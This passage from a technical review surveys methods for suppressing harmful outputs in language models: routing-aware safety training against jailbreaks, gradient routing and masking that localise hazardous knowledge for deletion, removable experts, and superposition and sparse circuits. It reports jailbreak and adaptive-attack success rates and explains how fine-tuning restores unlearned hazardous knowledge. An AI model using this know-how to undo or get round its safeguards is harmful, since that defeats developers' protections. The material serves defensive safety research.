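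Marbut and colleagues suggest that routing differences may identify experts that detect harm rather than those that produce refusals. This would fit the separation between harmfulness and refusal that Zhao and colleagues found in dense models.

### Training the experts instead of changing the route

Routers also let safety training succeed superficially. Fine-tuning can train the router to send harmful requests to experts that already refuse, while leaving the experts that would have answered unchanged. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this an alignment shortcut.

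To test for it, they fine-tuned all of OLMoE's weights for safety, then made the model process jailbreak prompts with the original model's routing. The share of harmless replies fell from at least 99% to between 54% and 61%, depending on the type of jailbreak. Much of the improvement therefore came from the new routing, although the experts had also changed to some extent.

Their own method, RASA, trains the experts and the router in alternation. It starts with pairs of prompts that make the same harmful request, one that the model refuses and a jailbreak version that it answers. RASA finds the experts that are more active on the jailbreak versions and trains only these to refuse, with the router frozen. It then freezes the experts and trains the router to treat both versions alike:

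$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{router}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} D\big(\bar p^{\,(l)}_{\text{refused}} \,\big\|\, \bar p^{\,(l)}_{\text{jailbreak}}\big)$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $L$ is the number of layers, and each $\bar p^{\,(l)}$ is the average routing distribution in layer $l$. The loss is zero when jailbreak prompts use the experts in the same proportions as the refused requests.

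Restoring the original routing reduced RASA's share of harmless replies only from 100% to between 94% and 96%. The comparison is biased towards RASA, because its experts learned to refuse under a frozen router that stayed close to the original. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the experts and router together, so restoring the original routing also mismatches them.

The table shows the results after training on all three types of jailbreak.

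| Measure | OLMoE | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless replies, range over three jailbreak types | 10–47% → 98–100% | 4–9% → 100% |
| Harmless prompts refused | 17% → 24% | 5% → 24% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 38% → 42% | 74% → 81% |

RASA made the models much safer on familiar jailbreaks without reducing their general knowledge, but Qwen refused almost five times as many harmless prompts. The protection also didn't always extend to other jailbreaks. When Qwen was trained on only one of the three types and tested on another, between 0% and 50% of its replies were harmless, and the share was below 20% in five of the six cases.

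An attack that took RASA into account succeeded 12% of the time against RASA and 60% of the time against ordinary fine-tuning, though the test covered only one attack, on OLMoE. When the attacker adapted over several turns of conversation, about half of the attempts succeeded, even against a version of RASA trained on conversations.

Liang and colleagues also tested whether the selected experts account for the protection. Restoring these experts' original weights reduced harmless replies from 100% to 31%, while restoring the same number of random experts left them at 92%. This difference is weaker evidence than it seems, because RASA had never trained most of the random experts, so there was little to undo. Better evidence is that copying the trained experts into the original model, without the retrained router, raised harmless replies from 10% to 74%.

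These results are compatible with the doubts about safety experts, because training can put a safeguard in an expert that didn't have one. Marbut and colleagues looked for experts that already handle refusal, while RASA selects experts that are active when refusal fails and trains them to refuse.

### A gate on the vocabulary

A gate can also act directly on the model's choice of words. Fofadiya (2025), in *Idea-Gated Transformers*, added one to Mistral 7B to keep it on topic. At each step, an extra component called the idea head estimates, for every token in the vocabulary, the probability $p_{\text{idea}}$ that it will appear somewhere in the next 20 tokens. Tokens with a low estimate receive a penalty:

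$$\text{gate} = \max\big(\alpha \ln(p_{\text{idea}} + \epsilon),\ \beta\big), \qquad z_{\text{final}} = z_{\text{token}} + \text{gate}$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the gate and rises to 0.5 during training. The tiny constant $\epsilon$ avoids taking the logarithm of zero, and $\beta = -2$ is the lowest value the gate can take. When $\alpha$ is 0.5, a token with an estimate of 50% loses about 0.35 logits. At 1% the formula gives −2.3, which the limit raises to −2, the same penalty as for every estimate below about 1.8%.

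The penalty is limited because the idea head makes mistakes, and without a limit a confident error could rule out the correct word. But the gate therefore can't completely block anything. Since every penalty lies between 0 and 2 logits, the gate can reduce a token's odds relative to another by a factor of at most $e^2$, or about 7.4. In the three-token example from the start of this reference, where the unwanted token had a probability of 70%, the largest penalty would lower it to 24%.

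Fofadiya reports that the gate lowered the probability of "Batman" by 95% for a sentence about a bat flying out of a cave. But with a limit of 2 logits, no token's probability can fall by more than about 86%. Either the measurement used a different setting or one of the figures is wrong.

The gated model predicted ordinary text slightly better than a version without the gate (perplexity 7.78 versus about 8.07; lower is better). The improvement may not be due to gating, because the idea head also added many trained parameters. The evidence that the model stays on topic is a few examples, including one where it kept describing bats while the ungated model switched to the superhero. Strong gating also increased the risk of repetitive text, so Fofadiya had to add a repetition penalty.

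The Idea-Gated Transformer filters words by relevance, not harm, so if the idea head predicts a harmful answer, the words in that answer pass with little penalty. A safety version would need a head that predicts which words are unacceptable in context, and its designers would face the same choice between tolerating the head's mistakes and blocking completely.

### Gradient routing

All these gates leave the unwanted material in the network. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) tried to control where a network stores that material. In ordinary training, every example can update almost every weight, so knowledge of a subject ends up spread across the network. Gradient routing restricts which part of the network can learn from chosen examples.

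It does this by masking the gradients at selected points. If $a$ is a layer's activations and $m$ is a mask of ones and zeros, the layer passes on

$$\tilde a = m \odot a + (1 - m) \odot \text{stop}(a)$$

The stop function leaves a value unchanged but prevents gradients from travelling back through it. Suppose two neurons have activations of 3 and 5, gradients of 0.2 and −0.4, and a mask of $(1, 0)$. Later layers still receive 3 and 5, so the mask doesn't change the model's prediction. But only the gradient of 0.2 travels back, so this example doesn't update the weights that feed the second neuron.

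The first unlearning experiment used a 28-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories. Cloud and colleagues wanted to remove its knowledge of stories that mention forests, trees or woodlands, which made up 20% of the data. They added extra neurons to some layers and trained the model from scratch. On selected words in the forest stories, they lowered the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, sometimes below zero. After training, they deleted the extra neurons and briefly fine-tuned the model on the other stories to repair the damage.

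They compared this with data filtering, which trains a new model without the forest stories, and with representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). RMU fine-tunes a finished model to scramble its internal states on the unwanted text, much as circuit breakers do. They then retrained each model on 64 forest stories to see how easily the knowledge returned.

When every forest story was labelled, filtering was the most resistant to retraining. Gradient routing's main drawback was a general loss of quality, which grew with the amount of data the researchers routed. After they corrected for this loss, gradient routing did about as well as RMU.

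### When some of the labels are missing

When the researchers labelled only some of the forest stories, gradient routing removed more knowledge of forests than filtering did, both before and after retraining. If a filter misses half of the forest stories, the model learns about forests from that half. Gradient routing also treats the missed stories as ordinary text, but much of what the model learns from them still ends up in the removable neurons.

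Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. They attribute it to the extra neurons, which learn from the labelled stories to predict forest words well. Those neurons are also active on unlabelled forest stories, where they reduce the prediction error, so the rest of the network has less to learn. A rival method that ran its removable part only on labelled stories didn't show the effect, which supports the explanation.

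Absorption also extends to related concepts. In another model, the researchers confined learning about the token "California" to a single dimension of the residual stream, and that dimension also came to represent Oregon, Texas and Sacramento. This broader absorption helps when the labels cover only part of a dangerous subject, but it could also pull useful knowledge into the region the developer plans to delete.

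Cloud and colleagues tested a larger model, with 700 million parameters, in which they routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", to chosen neurons. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on specialist biology text and by 1.94 on ordinary educational text, so the initial damage was not specific to biology. After a short repair on ordinary text and retraining on two biology examples, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on biology text but only 0.03 above it on ordinary text. The removal was therefore selective in the end, although two examples are a very light test of relearning.

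### Selective gradient masking

In the original method, some weights after the masked point can still learn from the unwanted text. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) prevented this in *Beyond Data Filtering* by masking the gradients of the weights themselves. Their version, selective gradient masking, reserves a few neurons and attention heads in every layer for the target subject and treats three kinds of text differently.

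| Text | Parts that run | Parts that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target subject | Whole network | Removable part only |
| Labelled as something else | Everything except the removable part | Everything except the removable part |
| Unlabelled or uncertain | Whole network | Whole network |

The second row teaches the rest of the network to work without the removable part, which reduces the damage from deleting it.

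To measure how much knowledge escapes, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million parameters on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target. They left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled, or 144 million tokens. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was therefore

$$\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.7\%$$

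For data filtering, leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses. In models with 8 to 64 million parameters, leakage fell as size increased. If that trend continued, large models could tolerate less accurate labels, but the largest model tested was tiny by current standards.

The researchers then trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and removed its biology knowledge. At the same performance on general subjects, it had less biology knowledge than a model trained without the biology articles, and less than one trained without the biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental science articles. However, training needed about 5% to 6% more computing to reach the same general performance.

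To test relearning, they fine-tuned each model on an equal mix of biology and other text until it predicted biology text as well as an unfiltered model did.

| How biology was removed | Training steps to relearn it | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU after training | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering biology and related subjects | 350 | 92 million |
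| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

Relearning was about seven times slower after deletion than after RMU. Part of the delay could come from the masked model's slightly weaker general ability. A filtered model with equally weak general ability relearned at about the same rate as the masked model in the later stages, which suggests that deletion resists relearning about as well as filtering does. Filtering is a high standard, but training on 92 million tokens still restored the knowledge.

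### Modules for different users

Deleting a subject takes it away from everyone, including vaccine researchers and security teams. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), a developer can keep the removable parts and switch them on for approved users. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every feed-forward layer:

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\, E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

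The formula resembles the one for a mixture-of-experts layer, but there is no learned router. The developer sets each $m_i$ to 1 or 0, so a prompt can't influence which modules run. The core network, $E_1$, is always on.

Roland and colleagues trained models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Switching off a module gave results close to those of a model trained without that subject, and one training run replaced five separate ones.

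Switching off the module for a topic doesn't completely remove a model's ability to predict text about it. In a test with children's stories, the researchers scored each result by the share of normal training an ordinary model would need to match it. The score was 61% with one topic's module switched off, 65% with filtering, and nearly 100% with the module on. Much of what helps a model predict stories about one topic comes from other stories, and neither switching off the module nor filtering removes that.

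GRAM resisted relearning about as well as filtering and much better than unlearning after training. The test limited fine-tuning to about half a million tokens, and the researchers expect that someone with more data could recover part of the knowledge even from a filtered model.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) extends the idea from knowledge to behaviour. It adds removable adapters to a frozen pretrained model and uses them during reinforcement learning with a monitor that consistently misses some kinds of bad behaviour. The largest models have 8 billion parameters in reinforcement learning and 32 billion in supervised fine-tuning.

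### Adding removable experts to a finished model

Selective gradient masking and GRAM both require training from scratch, which is expensive for a large model. Jin, Ma and colleagues (*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, 2026) instead tried to move hazardous knowledge out of the existing experts of an already trained mixture-of-experts model. Their method, REX, adds eight experts to each layer, copied from those used most for hazardous text relative to ordinary text. Further training on hazardous text updates only the new experts and the router, while training on ordinary text runs without the new experts. Extra losses train the router to send hazardous text to the new experts.

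The developer then deletes the new experts and applies a light version of RMU to the rest. The table shows accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology knowledge, where guessing scores 25%.

| Version of the model | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| Experts deleted | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| RMU alone | 41.6% | 33.3% | 48.5% |
| Experts deleted, then RMU | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
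| RMU alone, then ordinary fine-tuning | 78.8% | 81.0% | 71.5% |
| Experts deleted, then RMU, then ordinary fine-tuning | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning with the experts attached, then deletion | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |

Deletion alone left most of the knowledge in place. In Qwen3.5, accuracy fell from 58.2 to 37.9 points above guessing, so about 65% of the measurable knowledge remained.

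The best results after fine-tuning, in the last row, depend on the order of the steps. The developer applies RMU, reattaches the hazardous experts, fine-tunes the whole model and deletes the experts again before release. The router sends related text to those experts during fine-tuning, so deleting them removes much of what the model relearns. This protects against the developer's own later training, but people who download the released model don't have the deleted experts, so their situation is closer to the row above, where Qwen3.5's accuracy rose from 32.4% to 63.0%.

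This happened even though Jin and colleagues had removed the life-science material from the fine-tuning data. The test therefore measures how much knowledge comes back by accident. Someone who trained the model on biology could probably recover more.

### Closing a gate or deleting what lies behind it

The REX experiment compares suppression by RMU with deletion of experts in the same models. After both were applied to Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, fine-tuning returned accuracy almost exactly to its level after deletion alone (63.0% versus 62.9% in Qwen3.5, 64.6% versus 64.3% in Intern-S2). Fine-tuning apparently undid RMU's suppression but didn't restore the knowledge removed with the experts. The match doesn't hold in Gemma 4 or for cybersecurity knowledge, where more of the combined effect survived. But RMU alone lost most of its effect on biology in all three models, which fits the earlier evidence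 that ordinary fine-tuning easily undoes safety training.

Deleting an expert also prevents its use however a request is worded, whereas a router or a refusal direction can respond wrongly to an unusual request. GRAM's switches have the same advantage as long as the modules stay on the developer's servers. If the developer released the modules with the rest of the weights, anyone could switch them back on.

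However, deletion removes only what training put in the chosen region, and the developer has to pick the subject in advance. A gate is easier to change after release if a new danger appears or the gate blocks too much. Deletion can also remove related knowledge. REX lowered general knowledge scores by 4 to 6 points when it removed hazardous biology. Biology and health subjects accounted for 57% to 75% of that drop, although they make up only 15% of the questions.

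Some unwanted outputs rely only on knowledge that a developer can't delete without making the model less useful. An insult can consist entirely of ordinary words, and a model needs to recognise abuse to moderate it. A model can also use information supplied in the prompt, even if that information is no longer in its weights. Shilov and colleagues expect selective gradient masking to have this weakness, as data filtering does, and recommend combining it with other safeguards.

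## Side effects of suppression in dense networks, and what sparse weights change

Suppressing one output by steering a model's activations or deleting some of its experts often disturbs other outputs. One likely reason is superposition. A dense network, in which most weights are non-zero and take part in every computation, seems to represent more concepts than its layers have dimensions, so the concepts must overlap.

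### Fitting five features into two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated superposition in networks small enough to understand completely. Each network compresses a list of feature values $x$ into a shorter vector $h$, then tries to reconstruct the list:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction that represents feature $i$. In one experiment, the network had five features and two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and did not represent the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

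Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so each feature has a cosine of 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two. If one feature is 1 and the rest are 0, the network still computes 0.31 for the neighbours and −0.81 for the others. These false values are called interference. The ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, and a slightly negative bias $b$ reduces the positive ones. Errors remain when several features are active at once, but that is rare if each feature is usually zero.

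A space with $n$ dimensions holds only $n$ perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$, so larger networks have room for far more directions that barely overlap. Elhage and colleagues caution that it's unclear which of their findings carry over to real networks.

### How far a shift moves other concepts

Suppose that software shifts the residual stream $h$ by an amount $\alpha$ along a direction $u$, and that a later component reads another concept along a direction $v$. If both directions have length 1, the reading becomes

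$$v \cdot (h + \alpha u) = v \cdot h + \alpha \cos(u, v)$$

The side effect on the second concept is therefore the size of the shift multiplied by the cosine between the two directions.

For two random directions in $d$ dimensions, the typical cosine follows from symmetry. Rotate the axes so that $u$ lies along the first one. The cosine is then the first coordinate of $v$. The squares of all $d$ coordinates add up to 1, and no axis is special, so each square is $1/d$ on average. In a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, the typical size of the cosine is

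$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{4096}} = \frac{1}{64} \approx 0.016$$

A shift of 8 along $u$ moves a random other concept by about $8/64 = 0.125$. It moves a related concept that has a cosine of 0.4 with $u$ by 3.2, about 26 times as far. Directions for different kinds of refusal often have cosines of at least 0.4 with each other.

A developer who knows about the related concept can protect it. The shift

$$s = \frac{8}{0.84}\,(u - 0.4\,v)$$

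still moves the reading along $u$ by 8 but leaves the reading along $v$ unchanged, and at 8.7 it is only slightly longer than the original. The developer can protect several concepts in the same way, but not all of them. A shift leaves a concept alone only if it is perpendicular to that concept's direction. When there are more concepts than dimensions, the other directions will generally span the whole space, and then no shift except zero is perpendicular to every one of them. Some other concept has to move. The developer can choose which concepts to disturb, and can spread the disturbance thinly, but can't avoid it.

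Removing a direction entirely has the same problem. If a text contains only the related concept, at a strength of 5, the residual stream has a component of $5 \times 0.4 = 2$ along $u$. Removing that component lowers the reading of the related concept by $2 \times 0.4 = 0.8$, or 16%. A gate that responds to $u$ would also register 2 on this text, although the unwanted concept is absent.

### Small disturbances that add up

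Small changes of 0.125 can add up when a later neuron reads many concepts at once. If it sums the readings of 100 random concepts and the disturbances have random signs, the total disturbance is typically $0.125 \times \sqrt{100} = 1.25$. If the disturbances all have the same sign, the total is 12.5. Steering along the same direction at ten layers also moves a random concept's reading by 1.25 in total, ignoring what the layers do in between.

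Suppression disrupts related concepts most because the network already has to work despite interference from everything else in the text. If 100 unrelated features are active at a strength of 8 each, they produce a typical false reading of 1.25 for any other feature. An extra error of 0.125 on an unrelated feature adds little to that, but an extra 3.2 on a related one is well above it.

Non-linear layers can filter out some of this interference. With a bias of −2, a ReLU returns zero for false readings of 0.125 and 1.25, but it returns 1.2 for a false reading of 3.2. It also reduces the reading of a feature that is present from 5 to 3. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes the same trade-off, in which the decoder suppresses rare, small interference but also shrinks real values. The network can compensate for the shrinkage with larger weights, but the filter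 still removes interference only when a feature is absent. Once a feature is above the threshold, even a disturbance of 0.125 passes through.

Filtering can also fail when suppression goes too far. In the pentagon, feature values are never negative during training, so the strong interference of −0.81 is always negative and the ReLU always removes it. Subtracting 2 from a feature whose value is 1 leaves −1, which reverses the signs of all its interference. The two features on the opposite side then receive +0.81, which the ReLU lets through. Constant steering risks this whenever the unwanted concept is weak or absent, which is another reason to steer only when a condition is met or to stop at a limit.

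### Do related concepts really overlap?

The example assumed a cosine of 0.4 between related concepts. In experiments by Elhage and colleagues, however, features that often occurred together tended to be perpendicular, so suppressing one would not affect the other. The networks placed them in nearby directions only when there were too few dimensions to keep them perpendicular.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, found more overlap with realistic data. They trained a small network to compress lists showing which of 10,000 common words appeared in Wikipedia passages. With 200 dimensions, the words formed clusters by meaning, such as sports or proper names. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but returned when training penalised large weights, as language model training often does.

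Interference between related words can be useful. "Christmas" often appears in the same passages as "December", so a network that has stored "December" can use it as evidence for "Christmas". When the directions representing the two words point the same way, the network gets this evidence without extra weights. Suppressing one of the two concepts therefore adds noise to the other and also removes evidence that the network relies on.

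The network in this study only reconstructs lists of words, so it doesn't show how much the concepts in a chat model overlap. The geometric argument also assumes that every concept has a fixed direction, that later components read it linearly, and that nothing rescales the residual stream. It covers only the layer where the shift happens, but side effects also depend on every later layer. Superposition gives a reason to expect side effects, but Ong and colleagues found that the cosine between steering vectors only weakly predicts particular ones.

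### Interference between weights

Interference can occur in weights as well as in activations. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for examples in a one-layer transformer with 256 dimensions and 2.9 million parameters. They calculated the direct influence of each token, position and feature on the others and on the output. This gave 331 million "virtual weights", all derived from the much smaller set of real weights.

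The token "IN" occurs in capitalised words such as "ACETYLCHOLINE". Its largest direct effect on the next-token prediction was to raise the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so this connection can only make predictions worse. It seems to exist because all the model's connections have to share only 256 dimensions. It does little harm because other parts of the model lower the score of "utions" enough to cancel the effect.

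Suppressing or removing a component that cancels such interference could release errors unrelated to the unwanted output. Turner and colleagues didn't test this, but their results suggest the problem is limited. The virtual weights with the largest effects on the output were overwhelmingly helpful, and the most influential harmful ones were at least ten times weaker. Removing the least influential 70% raised the model's prediction loss by only about 0.01.

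### Training with most weights at zero

Elhage and colleagues suggested that a dense network may be a noisy imitation of a much larger network with few connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to train something closer to that larger network directly. They worked at OpenAI and trained small transformers on Python code with most of the weights fixed at zero. (Mixture-of-experts models are sparse in a different way, since the weights inside each expert are nearly all non-zero.)

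After each training step, the software keeps the largest weights in every matrix and sets the rest to zero. If a row contains 0.9, −0.02, 0.4 and 0.1 and the limit is two, the row becomes 0.9, 0, 0.4 and 0. Training can still update the zeros, so a weight can return if it grows large enough. The models start dense, and the limit usually tightens over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero. The researchers also allow only about a quarter of the activations at each point to be non-zero.

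Spreading a concept over hundreds of dimensions takes hundreds of weights to write it and hundreds more to read it. In a sparse network, which has few nonzero weights, it is more efficient to put the concept in one or two dimensions. Concepts that share no dimensions have a cosine similarity of exactly zero, so changing one doesn't directly change the other.

### Finding the smallest circuit

To test whether sparse models are less tangled, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. In one, the model has to close quoted text with the same mark that opened it, either a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the model that could still do it.

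They gave each node (a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a component reads from or writes to the residual stream) a mask $m_i$ of 1 or 0. A node with a mask of 0 always has its average activation $\bar x_i$, whatever the input:

$$x_i' = m_i x_i + (1 - m_i)\,\bar x_i$$

Training leaves the weights alone and adjusts only the masks, to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_i m_i$$

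The second term adds a penalty of $\lambda$ for every node kept. A mask that jumps between 0 and 1 has no useful gradient, so the researchers used the gradient of a smooth curve instead. They usually required the remaining circuit to reach a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

Averaged over the tasks, circuits in a sparse model had roughly one-sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model that predicted ordinary Python code about equally well.

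The circuit for closing quotations has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where that value determines which closing mark the model outputs.

Even this circuit isn't fully isolated. Its main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only nine of them, so suppressing those components would also affect whatever the other 32 connections do. In more complex tasks, Gao and colleagues found that concepts were still spread across several nodes that also had other functions, though much less than in dense models.

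A small circuit also makes failures easier to predict. Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the average, and the full model did fail on such lists, as did dense models of similar ability. Understanding a suppressor this well could show in advance which inputs it would miss.

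### Removing the circuit

Keeping the circuit and replacing everything else shows that the circuit is enough for the task. Gao and colleagues also did the reverse, ablating only the circuit's nodes, and performance on the task became much worse. The remaining components evidently couldn't make up for the loss, although self-repair often hides the effect of removing a part.

The removal test is the closest the study comes to suppression, since it eliminates an ability by disabling a few parts. But it measured only the damage to the task itself. A test of clean suppression would also need to measure how well the model performs on other tasks.

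Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, questioned whether the circuits show what the model does. Drori trained sparse models on simple English stories and mostly reproduced the main finding. The sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense one on two of three tasks, and their advantage on the third was weaker and less consistent.

But the same search could find circuits for abilities the model didn't have. Drori invented a nonsense task in which sentences about a girl had to continue with "when" and sentences about a boy with "is". A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with over 95% accuracy. The real task of choosing "he" or "she" needed about 10 nodes.

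In another test, the model had to complete sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him". The search used only sentences that named one boy and one girl, and it often found a circuit that chose the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name. This rule works for Leo and Mia but fails when both names are boys' names. The full model got 81% of same-gender sentences right, so it can't have been relying on that rule.

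Rescaling explains part of the problem. As in self-repair, it amplifies whatever is left after a deletion, so the few remaining nodes look more powerful than they were. When Drori held the rescaling fixed, the circuits became much larger but not reliably more faithful. Drori also set deleted nodes to zero, and thinks that replacing them with their average values, as Gao and colleagues did, may give more faithful results.

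Drori criticizes the method of finding circuits, not sparse training, but the criticism still matters for suppression. A developer who disabled a circuit like the one for Leo and Mia might leave the real mechanism active, and would find out only by testing the whole model.

### Bridges to dense models

Sparse models are unlikely to replace large dense ones, so Gao and colleagues also tried to link the two. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model and added a "bridge" before each attention layer and each feed-forward layer. One half of each bridge converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's by applying a linear map and then keeping only the largest values. The other half converts them back with only a linear map.

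Training rewards accurate translation. It also rewards hybrids, in which one model computes the early layers and the other computes the rest, for matching the dense model's predictions.

A researcher can then choose a change in the sparse model and carry it over to the dense one:

$$\Delta h_{\text{dense}} = s\,(a' - a)\,g$$

Here $a$ is the activation of one node in the sparse model, $a'$ is the activation it would have on a different prompt, $g$ is the direction the bridge assigns to that node, and $s$ is a strength between 0 and 1. Gao and colleagues took the node that distinguishes single from double quotation marks and set it to its value for a single mark. This made the four-layer dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted text with a single mark. In a second example, about whether a line of code should end in a colon, the effect was in the right direction but weaker.

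These two results are preliminary. The formula is also a form of activation steering that takes its direction from the bridge instead of from a difference of averages. The bridge may find a better direction, but concepts still overlap in the dense model, so the shift can disturb them.

### The cost of sparse weights

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Graphics processors are fast because they multiply large solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. Better software could reduce the gap, but the researchers don't expect sparse models of this kind to ever be as efficient as dense ones.

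With the total number of weights held constant, setting more of them to zero made circuits smaller but also made the model's predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of non-zero weights gave both smaller circuits and better predictions. The researchers haven't been able to keep circuits understandable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, so these models are far smaller than any current chat model.

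### What single weights do

A circuit describes one task, but a weight in it may do something else in another context. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested whether a single short rule could describe when a weight matters across all kinds of text.

They set one weight to zero and found the places where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 candidate rules, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*". To score a rule, the researchers restored the weight only where the rule applied, and then only where it didn't. If $C_0$ is the intact model's loss, $C_\varnothing$ is the loss without the weight, and $C_f$ is the loss with the weight restored where rule $f$ applies, then

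$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{C_f - C_0}{C_\varnothing - C_0}$$

If a rule is good, restoring the weight where the rule applies gives a high recovery, and restoring it everywhere else gives a low one. Suppose that removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it where the rule applies leaves an increase of 0.0001, the recovery is 90%. If restoring it elsewhere leaves 0.0009, the recovery is 10%. This rule passes, because the thresholds were a minimum of 75% where the rule applies and a maximum of 25% elsewhere. A rule also couldn't apply to more than half of the text. To count as robust, it also had to work reliably on ten samples of new text.

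| Model | Training text | Share of weights that are zero | Non-zero weights with a robust rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | Python code | about 99% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | Simple stories | about 98% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | Simple stories | none forced to zero | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | General text | none forced to zero | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, which have the same architecture and training text. Sparse training raised the share of non-zero weights with a robust rule about sixfold, but roughly nine in ten still had none. The test sampled weights only from the feed-forward layers. The rates also depended on which language model wrote the rules, although the order of the four tested models stayed the same.

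The true shares could be higher, because the rules could refer only to nearby words and not to meanings. But a rule describes only when a weight matters, and someone who wanted to suppress an output by changing a weight would also need to know what the weight does.

### Suppression in weight-sparse models

None of these studies tests whether unwanted behaviour is easier to suppress in a weight-sparse model. The models complete Python code or simple stories, and the experiments don't include refusals, toxic text or harmful requests. The expected benefit is an inference from smaller circuits. If fewer parts produce a behaviour and those parts have fewer other connections, disabling them should do less damage elsewhere.

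The sparse models contain ordinary inhibition. In one of Drori's circuits, a node responds to a girl's name and lowers the logit of "him". Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found that some weights of a neuron associated with verbs of speech, such as "shouted", seemed to suppress verbs about thinking. Researchers can see individual inhibitory connections more easily than in a dense model, but these connections only help select between ordinary words.

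Gao and colleagues suggest, as future work, training a bridged sparse model on a narrow subject such as refusal or deception. A direct test would take a sparse and a dense model of equal ability, suppress the same behaviour to the same degree in both, and compare what else changed. The models need equal ability because a weaker one has fewer capabilities that suppression could damage.

Researchers may be able to get simpler circuits without sparse training. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the computations of ordinary language models can be described about as sparsely with feed-forward neurons as with features from sparse autoencoders. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* a way to extract circuits from trained dense models without training a sparse one. Both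 approaches could help researchers find what to suppress, but they leave the dense model's weights unchanged, so changing one circuit can still affect others that share those weights.
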